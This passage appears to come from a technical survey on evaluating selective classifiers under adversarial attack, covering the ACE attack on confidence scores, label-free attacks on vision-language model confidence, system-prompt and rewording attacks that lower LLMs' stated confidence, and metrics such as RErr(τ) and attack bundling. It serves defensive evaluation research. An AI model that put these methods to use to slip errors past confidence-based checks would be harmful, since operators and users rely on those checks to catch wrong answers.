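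Area scores are more stable, because a small change in the target or the ranking usually moves them only a little. Traub and colleagues repeated their comparison on 500 random resamples of each test set and found stable rankings under both AURC and AUGRC. They didn't run the same test on coverage at a fixed accuracy, so their results don't measure how much less stable it is. Model A shows how unstable that coverage can be, although its errors were placed to produce that result.

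When the target is known only roughly, an evaluator can report coverage at several targets or average over a limited range. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some coverages are known to be irrelevant. The choice of range still needs a justification, because it can change which model scores better. Model A does better between 80% and 90% coverage, where confident errors make up 0.5% of all inputs for A and an average of 2.5% for model B. Between 50% and 80%, B does better, with no confident errors compared with 0.5% for A.

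## Why can accuracy mislead when inputs are adversarial?

Suppose an attacker alters 100 test inputs, and two models each label 60 of them correctly, so both have a robust accuracy of 60%. Model C gives all 40 of its wrong labels lower confidence scores than any of its right ones, while model D does the reverse.

With a 95% accuracy target, model C can answer 63 inputs, because 60 right out of 63 is 95.2%. Model D's running accuracy starts at zero and rises to only 60% by the time it has answered everything, so it never reaches the target and its coverage is zero.

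Accuracy depends only on how many errors a model makes, but a confidence threshold can remove only the low-confidence ones. A few high-confidence errors can therefore make the threshold useless. If three of model C's errors move to the top of its confidence ranking, its coverage at 95% accuracy is still 63%, because the first 63 predictions include all 60 correct ones. If a fourth error joins them, the best running accuracy is 60 out of 64, or 93.75%, so coverage drops to zero even though robust accuracy is 60% in both cases.

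Accuracy can also put two models in the wrong order. A model that labels only 40 of the 100 inputs correctly, but ranks all its errors last, can answer 42 inputs at 95% accuracy. Model D can't answer any at that level, yet its robust accuracy is much higher.

Whether an attack produces errors like model C's or like model D's depends partly on when it stops. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that get different labels, and the softmax score is usually low near it. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the input just across the boundary, where the classifier may be very unsure, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) point out in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. A threshold on the score would catch many of these errors. If the attack continues past that point, the classifier becomes confident in the wrong label, but robust accuracy is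 the same in both cases.

### Attacking confidence without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. ACE lowers confidence in correct predictions by altering images to bring them closer to the decision boundary, and raises confidence in wrong predictions by moving images further from it. If a change would alter the label, ACE tries a smaller one.

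In one example, a network called EfficientNet labels two pictures "tank". One shows a tank and the other a pair of binoculars. Before the attack, the network's confidence in the label is high for the tank and low for the binoculars. After the attack, its confidence is higher for the binoculars than for the tank.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the softmax score to measure confidence. In one version of the attack, the attacker has the complete model and may change each pixel value by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the attacker can only query the model for labels, prepares the changes on ten substitute networks, and may change each value by up to 0.05.

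The table compares AURC, where lower is better, before and after the attacks. The last column shows what AURC would be if every error ranked above every correct prediction. With an error rate of e, selective risk would then be 100% up to coverage e and e / c at any higher coverage c. Its average over all coverage levels is e × (1 − ln e).

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | AURC, no attack | AURC, substitute networks | AURC, complete model | Worst possible AURC |
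|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 45.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 9.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 6.7% | 36.0% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 8.1% | 29.8% | 57.2% | 61.7% |

Random confidence scores would give an AURC equal to the error rate, which is between 22% and 28% for these networks. So even the attacker who used substitute networks made every score worse than random. This attack probably affected ResNet50 most because the substitutes were also ResNet50 networks.

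The paper gives two different accounts of the effect on EfficientNet's most confident predictions. The introduction says about 20% of them are wrong under the strongest attack, while a figure caption says almost 100% of the most confident 20% are wrong. The AURC of 55.3% supports the caption, because it could not have exceeded about 40% if only a fifth of the top 20% had been wrong. EfficientNet misclassifies 22.3% of the images, so nearly all of its errors must have moved to the top of the confidence ranking. Its coverage at 95% accuracy would then be practically zero, even though its accuracy is still 77.67%.

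Other confidence methods failed too. Averaging the outputs of ten ResNet50 networks gave an AURC of 6.3% before the attack and 51.0% after it. With MC-dropout on MobileNetV2, AURC rose from 9.5% to 62.3%. Galil and El-Yaniv also trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain as part of its training, on CIFAR-10. At a fixed coverage of 64.8%, the attack raised its selective risk from 0.12% to 7.96%, which is higher than the 5.17% error rate it would have had without abstaining. If every error had been among the accepted predictions, the selective risk would have been 5.17 / 0.648, or 7.98%. Almost all the errors were therefore accepted, and nearly all the predictions that SelectiveNet withheld were correct.

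Some defences help against very small changes. When the limit on the change was 0.0005 instead of 0.005, AURC rose to 26.9% for a single ResNet50 but only 13.4% for the ten-network ensemble. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, also helped at the smaller limit, where EfficientNet's AURC was 14.5% with it and 29.2% without it. At the larger limit, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the one without adversarial training. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, which fits the results at the larger limit better than those at the smaller one.

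The smaller limit is also less realistic than it sounds. A change of 0.0005 is far smaller than one step in an 8-bit image file, about 0.004 on this scale, so saving the picture would erase it. The change matters only if the attacker can feed numbers directly to the network.

A company that monitors only its model's accuracy would not notice an ACE attack. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker could bankrupt the lender without increasing the model's error rate, by making the model most confident about applicants it already wrongly expects to repay.

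### Does the attacker need the right answers?

ACE needs the true label of every image it attacks, because the label determines whether to raise or lower the confidence score. An attacker who had those labels for a large number of inputs would often have little use for the model. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this and suggest two alternatives. The attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or an attacker who doesn't care which predictions are correct could raise confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject".

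Five years later, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested a version without true labels. They attacked four models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but the written answer had to stay the same, character for character. To check this, they saved each altered image as an 8-bit file and generated the answer again.

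Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set was tested on 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. AUROC was measured for seven confidence scores read from the model's output probabilities or internal activations. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 72% and 83%. When the attacker knew which answers were right, this median fell to 9% or less in all 12 combinations. After that attack, 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs were below 50%, the value expected from random scores, and the other was 52%.

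Khanmohammadi and colleagues set an acceptance threshold that let through 10% of the wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, accuracy among the accepted answers of one model, InternVL, fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, compared with the 50% it would have had if every answer had been accepted.

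An attacker without true labels uses the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering high scores, because those answers are probably right, and raising low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on the two scores for which they had separate calibration data, and AUROC fell to between 26% and 46%. The attack does less damage than one with true labels because the model's confidence is sometimes wrong, but a more reliable confidence score also guides the attacker better. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 80%, for example, would leave 20%, not zero.

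This removes much of the 2021 objection, but the attacker still had the complete model. The researchers also tried taking the confidence score from a separate model that read the question, image and answer. That score stayed reliable until the attacker gained access to the separate model too, and then it failed as completely as the internal scores. A separate checker can therefore help an operator who can keep attackers from accessing it.

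### Confidence that a language model puts into words

Many users of language models can't see these internal scores, but they can ask the model to write a confidence level next to its answer, such as "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether this stated confidence stays reliable when someone tampers with the text. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with some checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, and asked for confidence in four ways, including step-by-step reasoning and averaging over several answers.

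The first test used sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most. This small drop is a problem for a selective classifier, even though it may look like robustness. A threshold on stated confidence would accept almost as many answers as before, and more of them would be wrong.

Obadinma and Zhu then designed attacks to lower stated confidence by slightly rewording the question while keeping its meaning. The results varied a lot. One attack reduced confidence by 5.8 points on average over the two main models and three sets of questions, and another by 7.6 points. The second lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by about 18 points each. On GPT-4o, the two attacks tested reduced confidence by an average of 4.8 and 6.6 points.

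A different attack adds a string of words to the system prompt, the instructions that apply to every question. Its largest average reduction was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on one set of questions. In that test, every answer that had been right changed. Across all tests, the average reduction was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5.

Unlike ACE, these attacks often change the answers, so the results don't separate the effect on confidence from the effect on accuracy. An average drop in confidence also doesn't show whether the ranking of answers changed. If every score fell by ten points, right answers would still rank above wrong ones as often as before. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise confidence, which would be a more direct way to get wrong answers past a threshold. They expect less room for such attacks because the models already state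 high confidence.

In a more worrying experiment, they removed words from the questions one after another, starting with the most important. Answers changed more and more often, but average stated confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A confidence score that barely changes when most of the question is missing is unlikely to react reliably to a subtle attack.

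All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' main results don't settle this because they leave out stated confidence.

### When the operator is the adversary

In these attacks an outsider tampers with the input. The company that runs the model can also abuse abstention without altering any inputs, because it controls the model. Rabanser shows in his thesis that confidence scores can be manipulated to hide errors or deny people service while accuracy stays high.

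Suppose a lender's model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 applicants, with a confidence score of 0.95 for each applicant. The lender wants to turn away 40 people from one district without openly rejecting them. It changes the model to lower their scores to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.9, and tells them that the system is too uncertain to decide. If the model classifies 38 of the 40 correctly, the usual metrics don't look suspicious. Accuracy at full coverage is still 95%, selective accuracy is 912 out of 960, also 95%, and coverage has fallen only from 100% to 96%.

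The first part of Rabanser's proposed two-part audit is a calibration check. In the example, 95% of the predictions with a score of 0.6 are right, a gap of 35 percentage points. The auditor has to check each confidence level separately, because the same gap averaged over all 1,000 applicants is only 1.4 points.

The second part is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The proof lets the lender demonstrate that the results come from the model it has committed to, while keeping that model secret. Otherwise, a dishonest lender could show the auditor one model and use another on its customers.

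The model still passes this check if the auditor's test set contains nobody from the district, because the low scores never appear. A gap gives the auditor a specific group of refusals to ask about, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since an honestly trained model can also be underconfident about an unusual group.

### High selective accuracy with almost no coverage

Selective accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a classifier accepts 900 of 1,000 unaltered inputs and labels 882 correctly, for a selective accuracy of 98%. An attacker then lowers the confidence of every prediction, and the classifier accepts only 20 inputs. It labels all 20 correctly, so selective accuracy rises to 100%. Someone who saw only that number would think the classifier had withstood the attack, but people must now review 980 abstentions instead of 100.

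This attack needs no true labels, because the attacker pushes every score in the same direction. Obadinma and Zhu's results suggest how it might work on stated confidence. In one test, an attack lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence from 83.6% to 66.2%. A system that withholds answers below 75% confidence would have accepted an answer of average confidence before the attack and withheld it afterward.

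Coverage at a fixed accuracy can also fail to show the collapse if the evaluator chooses a new threshold after the attack. Lowering all scores by the same amount doesn't change their order, so a lower threshold accepts the same 900 inputs and the measured coverage stays the same. But the deployed classifier still uses its old threshold and abstains on 98% of its inputs.

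## How are the measures defined when an attacker chooses the inputs?

A measure's value under attack depends on when the evaluator sets the threshold, which inputs count in the denominator, what the attacker is trying to achieve, and how the evaluator combines several attacks.

Suppose a classifier with a fixed threshold receives ten inputs, first clean (unaltered) and then attacked.

| Inputs | Clean | Attacked |
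|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right, accepted | wrong, accepted |
| 3, 4 and 5 | right, accepted | withheld |
| 6 and 7 | right, accepted | right, accepted |
| 8 | wrong, accepted | wrong, accepted |
| 9 | wrong, withheld | wrong, accepted |
| 10 | wrong, withheld | wrong, withheld |

The attack turns two correct answers into confident errors, makes the classifier withhold its answers to three inputs it used to answer correctly, and leaves two correct answers unchanged. The classifier still accepts the error it accepted before the attack, and one error it used to withhold is now above the threshold.

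| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean coverage | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Clean selective error | 1 / 8 | 12.5% |
| Coverage under attack | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Selective error under attack | 4 / 6 | 66.7% |
| Confidence-thresholded robust error, RErr(τ) | 4 / 9 | 44.4% |
| Confident errors as a share of all inputs | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The last three rows count the same four confident errors but divide them by different numbers. Three papers could therefore report error rates of 40%, 44% and 67% for the same classifier and attack. Combining clean coverage with accuracy under attack would also mislead, because the classifier's coverage on the attacked inputs is not 80%.

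### Where the threshold comes from

An operator has to set the threshold before an attack happens. The usual method is to set it on clean data and keep it fixed when computing the measures on attacked inputs.

The alternative is a post-hoc threshold, which the evaluator chooses after seeing which attacked inputs the classifier got wrong. In the example, suppose inputs 6 and 7 have the highest scores under attack. The evaluator could set a post-hoc threshold that accepts only those two and report 100% selective accuracy at 20% coverage. With the original threshold, selective accuracy is 33%.

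No deployed system could use the post-hoc threshold, because choosing it requires the true labels of inputs that the attacker hasn't sent yet. The result also leaves out how many clean inputs the stricter threshold would reject.

A post-hoc threshold is still useful for testing a confidence score because it gives the best coverage any threshold could reach on those attacked inputs. The coverages of models C and D in the previous section use post-hoc thresholds.

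Before deployment, an operator can also attack some held-out data and use the results to set the threshold. This threshold may fail if a real attacker does better than the simulated one.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, use a two-stage protocol that rules out post-hoc thresholds. They first take 1,000 held-out clean images, keep those the network labels correctly, and choose a threshold that accepts at least 99% of them. If the network labels 960 correctly, the threshold may reject at most nine of them. They then attack 1,000 other images and measure the error at that threshold.

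The 99% is a true positive rate (TPR), where the positives are clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. It limits how many right answers the threshold rejects but not how many errors it accepts, so it isn't an accuracy target. In the ten-input example, the threshold accepts all seven right answers and one error, which gives a TPR of 100% but a clean selective accuracy of 87.5%.

Stutz and colleagues chose such a high rate because they consider it unacceptable to withhold many right answers on clean inputs. They don't use AUROC as their main measure because it includes thresholds that would do that. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best version of their method depended on the measure. Of seven versions, the one with the highest AUROC, 74%, had an error of 43.0% at the 99% threshold. The version with the lowest error, 32.8%, had an AUROC of 64%.

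*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser operating point, TPR-95, which rejects at most 5% of correctly classified inputs, and reports accuracy among the inputs the classifier accepts. The table gives the results for two networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The attack is ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in small steps and brings the image back within the permitted limit after each one.

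| Training | Inputs | Accuracy without abstaining | TPR-95, softmax score | TPR-95, true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100.0% |
| Standard | attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial | clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarial | attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

On clean images, the adversarially trained network reaches 87.39% selective accuracy at about 90% coverage. Reaching 95% accuracy would require a stricter threshold than TPR-95. For the standard network, abstaining slightly lowers accuracy under attack, because the threshold rejects a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

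That result also suggests that the threshold came from clean images. The standard network gets 22 of the 10,000 attacked images right. A threshold that kept 95% of those 22 correct answers would keep at least 21, so selective accuracy would be at least 0.21%, but it is 0.18%.

The last column uses what Pang and colleagues call true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A deployed classifier can't calculate it because it doesn't know the correct label. True confidence is a benchmark for how much a better confidence score could help. With true confidence as the score, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack would rise from 57.23% to 88.75% at the same operating point. Pang and colleagues trained an extra part of the network to estimate true confidence without the label.

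### What the robust error counts

Once the threshold τ is fixed, Stutz and colleagues calculate the confidence-thresholded robust error. Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts x, as before, and let w(x) be 1 if it accepts x and labels it wrongly. Then:

RErr(τ) = Σₙ max w(xₙ + δ) / Σₙ max g(xₙ + δ)

Each maximum covers every change δ that the threat model allows, including no change. The numerator is the number of test inputs for which the attacker can get a wrong label accepted. The denominator is the number of test inputs for which the classifier accepts at least one permitted version, whether it labels that version correctly or not. When τ = 0, the classifier accepts everything, so RErr(τ) equals one minus robust accuracy.

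Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Stutz and colleagues therefore use only two versions of each input, the clean one xₙ and the strongest attacked one they found, x̃ₙ:

RErr(τ) ≈ Σₙ max{w(xₙ), w(x̃ₙ)} / Σₙ max{g(xₙ), g(x̃ₙ)}

In the ten-input example, the numerator is 4 (inputs 1, 2, 8 and 9). The denominator is 9 because the classifier accepts every input except the tenth in at least one version, clean or attacked. Inputs 3, 4 and 5 count in the denominator because the classifier accepted their clean versions. Selective error under attack excludes these three inputs, so it is 4/6 instead of 4/9.

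Because RErr(τ) keeps these inputs, the attacker cannot raise it without causing new errors. Suppose the attacker also makes the classifier withhold inputs 6 and 7. Selective error under attack rises from 4/6 to 4/4, or 100%, but RErr(τ) is still 4/9. However, RErr(τ) counts an abstention caused by the attack as a success for the defence, even though abstaining may have drawbacks.

The two-version calculation can give an error that is too high or too low. The classifier might accept some other version of the tenth input and label it correctly, which would raise the denominator to 10 and lower the error to 40%. A weak attack makes the calculated error too low, because it misses errors that belong in the numerator. If the attack finds every possible confident error, the calculated value is therefore an upper limit on the true one.

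### What the attack is trying to do

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes can miss confident errors, for the reasons given in the previous section. An attack that maximizes the model's loss can miss them too, because the loss depends on the probability of the true label, while the threshold is applied to the probability of the predicted label.

Suppose there are three classes and a confidence threshold of 0.6. For one altered image, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.10 to the true class and 0.45 to each of the other two. For another, it assigns 0.20 to the true class and 0.80 to one wrong class. An attack that maximises loss selects the first image because its loss is higher, but the classifier withholds its prediction for that image, whereas it would have made a confident error on the second.

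Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed a different attack, MaxConfidence, in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (2019). It looks for the wrong label with the highest possible confidence. As Stutz and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the most confident result. With ten classes, that takes nine attacks on each input.

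*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to attack a single input this way if the threshold is at least one half. A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted label, so if the most confident wrong label is below the threshold, every other wrong label is too.

This rule can fail at a lower threshold. Suppose the classifier gives one altered image a probability of 0.45 for a wrong class and 0.50 for the true class, and gives another 0.40 for the wrong class and 0.30 for each of the other two classes. The attack keeps the first image because its wrong-class probability is higher, but the classifier still labels that image correctly. With a threshold of 0.35, the second image would have been a confident error.

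Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot measure a failure rate, the share of all inputs for which the attack produces a confident error. A success-fail curve plots the success rate, the share of clean inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, against this failure rate as the threshold moves. In the ten-input example, one point on the curve has 70% success and 40% failure. A stricter threshold withholds more inputs, which can lower both rates, so the curve shows how much success is lost as failures fall.

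Stutz and colleagues run one attack that raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently highest, instead of attacking every class separately. This takes less computation, but the attack may end up targeting a class for which it fails.

An attacker may also want the classifier to abstain. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses separate attacks to cause abstentions and confident errors. The first makes the highest class probability as low as possible. The second raises the probability of each wrong class in turn and keeps the strongest result, much as MaxConfidence does. Testing with only one of these attacks can miss a weakness, because a classifier that resists confident errors may still be easy to push below its threshold.

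### The worst case for each input

Many papers report a separate error rate for each of several attacks. In a hypothetical example by Goodfellow, three attacks produce error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. The average of 38% is irrelevant to an attacker who can use the third attack.

Even the highest rate in the list can be too low. Goodfellow gives an example with two inputs and two attacks, where one attack fools the model only on the first input and the other only on the second. The model's error rate is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each input succeeds on both. With n inputs and n attacks that each fool the model on a different input, the error rate is 1/n under any single attack and 100% when the attacker picks the best attack for each input.

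Goodfellow calls the combined approach attack bundling. The evaluator runs every attack on every input, keeps the most damaging result for each input, and then calculates the error rate. Like any error rate measured by attacks, this is a lower limit on the true worst-case error rate.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow lists several situations where this assumption is doubtful. A service might ban an account that sends suspicious inputs, a model with random components might respond differently when the chosen attack is repeated, or the attacker might have too little time. An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid the ban by testing attacks privately.

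Stutz and colleagues applied the same principle to confidence thresholds. They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. The table gives the error on SVHN at the 99% threshold for their method (CCAT) and for adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Method | Strongest single attack | Worst case for each input |
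|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 39.1% |

One attack found nearly all of the errors for adversarial training but missed about two fifths of those for CCAT, and the next-best attack on CCAT reached only 13.7%. Reporting only the strongest single attack would have made CCAT's advantage look like 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

The number of steps in an attack and its starting point can matter even more. When Stutz and colleagues ran their confidence-maximising attack on SVHN for 200 steps from the clean image, the error was 5.0% for CCAT and 46.2% for adversarial training. With 1,000 steps, CCAT's error rose to 22.8%, but the error for adversarial training rose only to 49.9%. When the attack started from a random point, CCAT's error was only 5.2% even after 2,000 steps.

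Stutz and colleagues interpret these differences as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack. The differences are also a reason to trust CCAT's 39.1% less than the 56.0% for adversarial training, because if changing the starting point or adding steps keeps finding errors, a better attack may well find more.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that predictions on attacked images can fall below the threshold and be withheld. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains a network to label attacked images correctly with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues suspected that this is why it fails against changes that are larger than those used in training, or of a different kind.

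Half of the images in each training batch are clean and have their usual labels. For the other half, the target probabilities combine the true label with an equal probability for every class:

target = λ × true label + (1 − λ) × equal probabilities

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

Here δ is the change to the image, ε is the largest change allowed in training, and ρ controls how quickly the target moves towards equal probabilities. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. With ten classes, a change one tenth the size of ε gives a λ of 0.35 and a target of 41% for the true class. A change half the size of ε gives a target just above the 10% of a random guess.

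Training therefore does little to make the network label a heavily altered image correctly, so the network looks very weak when measured by robust accuracy. Against the confidence-maximising attack on SVHN, CCAT without a threshold had a higher error than adversarial training (91.0% versus 56.9%), but it had a lower error when both classifiers could abstain at the 99% threshold (38.5% versus 54.9%).

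The next table gives RErr(τ) at the 99% threshold, using the worst case for each input. "Half" means adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and "full" means training only on attacked images. All the methods used ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03 in training.

| Test set | Permitted change | Adversarial training, half | Adversarial training, full | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 56.0% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
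| SVHN | ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 88.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | ℓ₂, ε = 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, ε = 2 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 52.2% |

On SVHN, CCAT had a lower error against all three kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than both versions of adversarial training against the changes used in training, and it had an advantage only against ℓ₂ changes. Each figure comes from 1,000 attacked images, so sampling error alone could shift it by up to about three percentage points either way.

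RErr(τ) also includes errors that the classifier makes without any attack, and CCAT makes fewer of these on CIFAR-10 than the half version of adversarial training. Without these errors, CCAT's error against the changes used in training is 59.9%, compared with 47.6% for the half version, so the gap is 12.3 percentage points instead of 5.7.

### What stronger attacks found

Three years later, Chen and colleagues attacked CCAT again while testing their own defence. They combined AutoAttack with their attack on each wrong class. They counted an input as an error if the classifier mislabelled or withheld the clean version, or if the attack produced a confident error. The threshold withheld 5% of correctly labelled clean images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

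| Test set | Largest ℓ∞ change | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 (0.031) | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN | 16/255 (0.063) | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 (0.063) | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% |

CCAT's advantage on SVHN disappeared for both sizes of change. Its advantage against larger changes remained only on MNIST, where adversarial training failed completely once the changes were larger than those used in training.

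These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results, because the thresholds, error measures and permitted changes differ. Still, the SVHN error for adversarial training at the smaller limit is close to the earlier 56.0%, while CCAT's error rose from 39.1% to 54.7%. A change in the error measure alone would probably have affected both methods. Chen and colleagues say CCAT did poorly because their attack was stronger than the one in the original paper.

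The errors they found are valid even though they had an interest in showing that a rival method was weak, because an adversarial example that the classifier accepts and mislabels is a failure no matter who produced it. They tested only ℓ∞ changes, so their results don't show whether CCAT's large advantage against ℓ₂ changes would hold under a stronger attack.

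## Should an abstention count as an error?

RErr(τ) counts an abstention caused by an attack as a success for the defence. Other evaluations count every abstention as an error, and Chen and colleagues penalise abstentions less as the attacker's change gets larger. For one of the classifiers they tested, the error rate is about 4% under one rule and more than 99% under another, with the same limit on the attacker's changes.

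In the formulas below, f(x) = ⊥ means the classifier abstains on x. The expression 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

### Two simple rules

Standard robust error counts an input if any permitted change x′ gets something other than the right label y:

R(f) = average over test inputs of max 1{f(x′) ≠ y}

In the attacked ten-input table from the previous section, only inputs 6 and 7 keep a right label, so standard robust error is 8/10.

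One reason for counting an abstention as an error is that whoever sent the input needed a label and didn't get one. It also prevents a defence from scoring well by refusing to answer. *Robust Privacy* (2026), a paper on attacks that extract private information from a model's outputs, made its models return a label every time when testing these attacks. Otherwise, an attack might have failed only because the model refused to answer.

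The other simple rule is robust error with detection, which Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines. Abstaining on a clean input is an error, but abstaining on an altered one is not:

R_det(f) = average over test inputs of max{ 1{f(x) ≠ y}, max 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} }

The error in the ten-input table is 5/10, which counts the four confident errors and input 10, on which the classifier abstains even when the input is clean. If clean abstentions did not count as errors, a classifier that always abstained would have an error of zero.

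The two results differ because of inputs 3, 4 and 5, which the classifier labelled correctly until the attack made it abstain. Those who prefer robust error with detection consider refusing a tampered input a valid decision.

### A weakness that free abstention hides

Chen and colleagues object that "altered" includes changes too small to matter. Their main example is CCAT, the training method that lowers a network's confidence the more an image differs from the original. They tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

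CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of the clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, CCAT abstained after some change of 0.02 or less to the pixel values, which is about five of the 255 steps between black and white. An attacker could therefore make it abstain on almost any digit without visibly altering the image.

CCAT's training target explains much of this. With a training limit of 0.3, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target probability for the true class from 100% to about 55%. A threshold that accepts 99% of correctly labelled clean images is probably well above 55%.

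The 99.30% is a worst-case figure. It means a damaging change exists for nearly every image, not that CCAT would reject an image with the same amount of random noise.

### A charge that depends on the size of the change

Chen and colleagues replace the two fixed rules with a rejection loss ℓ(r), the cost of abstaining on an input that the attacker has moved a distance r. The cost is highest for a clean input and never rises as r grows. They use two versions:

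step loss: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp loss: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

The step loss counts an abstention as a full error if the perturbation is no larger than some fraction α₀ of the attacker's limit ε, and does not penalize it otherwise. The ramp loss falls gradually as the perturbation grows, linearly if t = 1 and faster at first if t is larger.

For each test input, the attacker picks the change that gives the classifier the highest loss. The loss is 1 for a confident error, ℓ(r) for an abstention and 0 for a correct label. The total robust loss is the average of these worst-case losses.

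This figure depends on the choice of ℓ, and different users will choose differently. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of robust error, from which anyone can calculate the loss for their own ℓ:

s(α) = the share of test inputs for which the attacker can cause an abstention with a change of at most αε, or a confident error with a change of at most ε

At α = 0, only abstentions on clean inputs count as errors, so s(0) is robust error with detection. At α = 1, every abstention counts as an error, so s(1) is standard robust error.

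In the ten-input table, suppose the smallest changes that make the classifier abstain on inputs 3, 4 and 5 are 10%, 40% and 80% of ε. The curve starts at 50% and rises to 60% at α = 0.1, 70% at α = 0.4 and 80% at α = 0.8. A step loss with α₀ = 0.2 counts the abstention on input 3 as an error but not those on inputs 4 and 5, so the total robust loss is 60%, the height of the curve at α = 0.2.

With a straight ramp, the three abstentions cost 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Adding the five inputs that cost 1 each gives 6.7 out of 10, or 67%. The area under the curve is also 67%:

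0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 67%

The general formula, for a loss that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε, is:

total robust loss = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε)

This is a weighted average of the curve, with the most weight where the penalty for abstaining falls fastest. The step loss puts all the weight on α₀, and the linear ramp weights every α equally.

The size of the change, r, is an imperfect measure of what an abstention costs the operator. A human reviewer takes as long over an image altered by 0.02 as over one altered by 0.4, so the cost of review doesn't fall as r grows. The penalty for abstaining falls because images with larger changes are harder to classify correctly, so it is less reasonable to expect a right label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could also depend on the input itself.

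### What happens to the rankings

Chen and colleagues also built a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR runs a small attack on each input and abstains if the label changes. It therefore withholds labels for inputs close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, CPR's attack searches within 0.0055 of the input, less than a fifth of the smaller limit Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker.

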